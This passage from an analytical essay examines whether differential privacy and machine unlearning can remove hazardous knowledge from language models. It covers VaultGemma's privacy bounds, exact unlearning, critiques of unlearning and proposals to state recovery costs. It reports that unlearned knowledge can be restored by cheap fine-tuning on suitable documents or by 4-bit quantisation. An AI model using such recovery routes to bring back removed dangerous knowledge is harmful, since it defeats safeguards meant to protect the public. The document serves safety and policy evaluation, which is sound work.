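With $\varepsilon = 1$, 28 documents are enough to make the limit useless. If a model trained without them would output the fact once in a trillion attempts, a model trained with them could output it every time without violating the guarantee.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help, but the developer would have to know how many documents contain the fact in order to choose it. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) describes this limitation for secrets shared within groups of unknown size. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) notes that differential privacy can protect a secret no better than leaving out one person's data would.

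Google has trained a model with 1 billion weights, VaultGemma, under differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It also gives a second number, $\delta$, of about one in nine billion, which is a small extra probability that the relaxed form of the guarantee allows on top of the ratio. Adding up the steps of the chain shows how this allowance grows for a fact in $m$ sequences:

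$$\delta_m = \delta\,\frac{e^{m\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

With VaultGemma's figures, $\delta_m$ passes 1 at 13 sequences, so these two numbers rule nothing out for 13 or more. A closer analysis of the training run might raise that threshold. But the training data can include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, so a single short document could account for seven of the 13.

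According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the practical effect is that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many.

A model may fail to learn a fact even when the guarantee is weak, because the noise can prevent much more learning than the guarantee rules out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, repeating each fact up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, but with an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less it learned none, including those that appeared 900 times in total.

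The noise affects harmless facts as well as hazardous ones. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a similar Google model trained without differential privacy. But when Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on AI topics, about 43 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52 percent for the other Google model and 28 percent for GPT-2 XL, which predates most of those topics. At this setting, the noise kept the model from learning many harmless facts, but the model probably still learned much of what many documents repeat.

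Differential privacy would suit one kind of hazard, a detail that appears in only one document and that nobody could infer from the others. Its advantage over filtering is that the developer wouldn't have to find the document. However, the model would also lose every harmless detail that is equally rare.

### What exact unlearning guarantees

Unlearning can avoid the problem of repetition, because a forget set can hold all $m$ documents at once. Triantafillou and colleagues state the retraining standard in the terms of differential privacy. Let $A(D)$ be the model that training produces from the data $D$, let $S$ now be the forget set, and let $U$ be the model after unlearning. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

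$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without $S$. This is exact unlearning.

It guarantees that the documents in $S$ no longer influence the model, but the knowledge may still be there, as with the Ross family. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. After retraining without them, the model no longer recognises the star, but it still recognises circles because many others remain in the data. If the forget set had contained only the two circles, retraining would have changed almost nothing, and leaving the model alone would have been correct. Similarly, if other documents contained the same hazardous knowledge, a developer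 could leave every weight unchanged and truthfully certify, to within a small $\varepsilon$, that it had unlearned one of them.

Bogen and colleagues give a real example in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images include people's own photographs of the character. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a similar result with TOFU's invented authors. A model trained without the forget set still gave correct information in many of its answers about the missing authors, even on points that looked hard to guess. The paper suggests that the missing biographies resemble the remaining ones closely enough for the model to infer some of the answers.

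Exact unlearning can even require a model to store more about its training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget, and proves lower bounds on how much a learning method must memorise to handle arbitrary deletion requests. As a simple illustration, suppose a model stores only the largest number in its data. The datasets {5, 9} and {7, 9} both produce the model 9. After the 9 is deleted, the new model should be 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, but there is no way to tell which from the 9 alone. The original model would have had to store something about the other numbers too.

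For dangerous knowledge, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a stronger goal. They call this goal "unlearning" and the older one "untraining". The model should match one retrained without any example of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. That would remove the circles as well. But they concede that developers may be unable to specify all those examples in practice, and that some general abilities have no natural set of examples behind them.

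### What unlearning can promise

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty specialists in machine learning, law and policy, argue that unlearning is oversold. A model may still produce similar material after data is removed from its training, and suppressing outputs leaves the data's influence in place. Neither method controls what people do with the outputs. The group compares a language model to a personal computer, which can help someone write a musical or commit fraud, and contrasts it with a toaster, which can't design a weapon but can't do much besides make toast. Nobody has found a way to build a computer that does everything except fraud, and the group doubts that anyone can use unlearning to build a model that does everything except one forbidden thing.

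Triantafillou, who also signed this critique, answers part of it in the later paper. She and her colleagues agree that researchers use one word for different problems, but they take this as a reason to define each problem properly and build methods for it. They deliberately leave aside whether removing knowledge after training has inherent limits. Ren and colleagues offer another partial answer, suggesting that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues partly agree, since they think suppression is often what interested parties really want.

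The critique is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show that unlearning is useless. Bogen and colleagues accept that it can make some unsafe outputs less likely. They also thought the methods were unlikely to improve much soon, which now looks too pessimistic. By 2026, CIR combined with MCU kept WMDP biology scores near chance after relearning, though only for a small set of facts. Bogen and colleagues also argue that a model could explain a recipe the user already has, but they rely on hypothetical cases and don't measure how much this would help.

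### Stating what recovery would cost

Bogen and colleagues want policymakers to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts and not whether the results are perfect. To judge that, a regulator needs something more informative than "removed" or "not removed". One candidate is the cost of recovery, meaning what a particular kind of attacker would have to spend to get the knowledge back. For a model that has unlearned an imaginary kingdom, the claim might read like this:

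> Someone who has downloaded the weights but knows nothing about the kingdom and has no text about it can't raise the model's score above 32 percent with $1,000 of computing time. A model that never learned about the kingdom scores 30 percent after the same training.

Leaving out any of these conditions could make the claim misleading. For example, Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of less than $100 for reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* applies only to someone who already has suitable documents. The claim also has to include the test used, since estimates of how much retraining filtered models need vary enormously with what counts as recovery.

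The claim should also cover the forms in which people will run the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under quantisation to 4 bits per weight, so someone could restore the knowledge with almost no effort, or even by accident. According to the paper, anyone who relies on unlearning for safety certification needs to know this.

Experiments can't prove that recovering removed knowledge takes some minimum amount of effort. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed, and a failed one shows only that this attack didn't work. Domingo-Ferrer applies a firmer measure from cryptography to privacy. Finding an item that contains $H$ bits of information by trying every possibility is like guessing a random $H$-bit key, which he considers infeasible from about 64 bits. But a missing fact may contain very few bits for someone who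 knows the subject. Choosing among four equally likely options takes only two bits, and supporting facts can reduce that further.

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* describes two advantages of differential privacy that a recovery cost lacks. The privacy guarantee doesn't weaken as technology improves or new data appear, whereas a recovery cost falls as computing gets cheaper and attacks get better, so any estimate of it needs a date. An agency can also publish its whole method, apart from the random numbers, for outsiders to check. A developer can't safely publish a list of hazardous facts, so a trusted evaluator would have to repeat the tests. Even so, publishing a number is useful even if it shows that protection is weak. Critics could point out how little an $\varepsilon$ of 39.91 guaranteed in the 2020 census because they knew the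 figure.

Some existing documents contain parts of such a claim. VaultGemma's developers state exactly what their guarantee covers, though it concerns privacy. Bogen and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, that defines high risk partly by whom a model could help, such as anyone with basic training in a relevant field. This definition identifies an attacker, but it sets a threshold for what the model can do and doesn't estimate how hard it would be to restore what a developer has removed.

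*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* objects that legal frameworks treat deletion as all or nothing, while technical methods achieve it only to a degree. Courts have sometimes accepted less than complete deletion. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that when Google had to remove search results about a person, it needed measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users searching from within the EU from reaching the links, but did not have to remove them worldwide. Bogen and colleagues expect a similar approach to personal data in AI models, with suppression judged by how hard it is to extract the information. A regulator who applied that standard to hazardous knowledge would have to specify whom the measures should discourage, since having to spend $100 on computing time would deter almost no one who already had the right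 documents.
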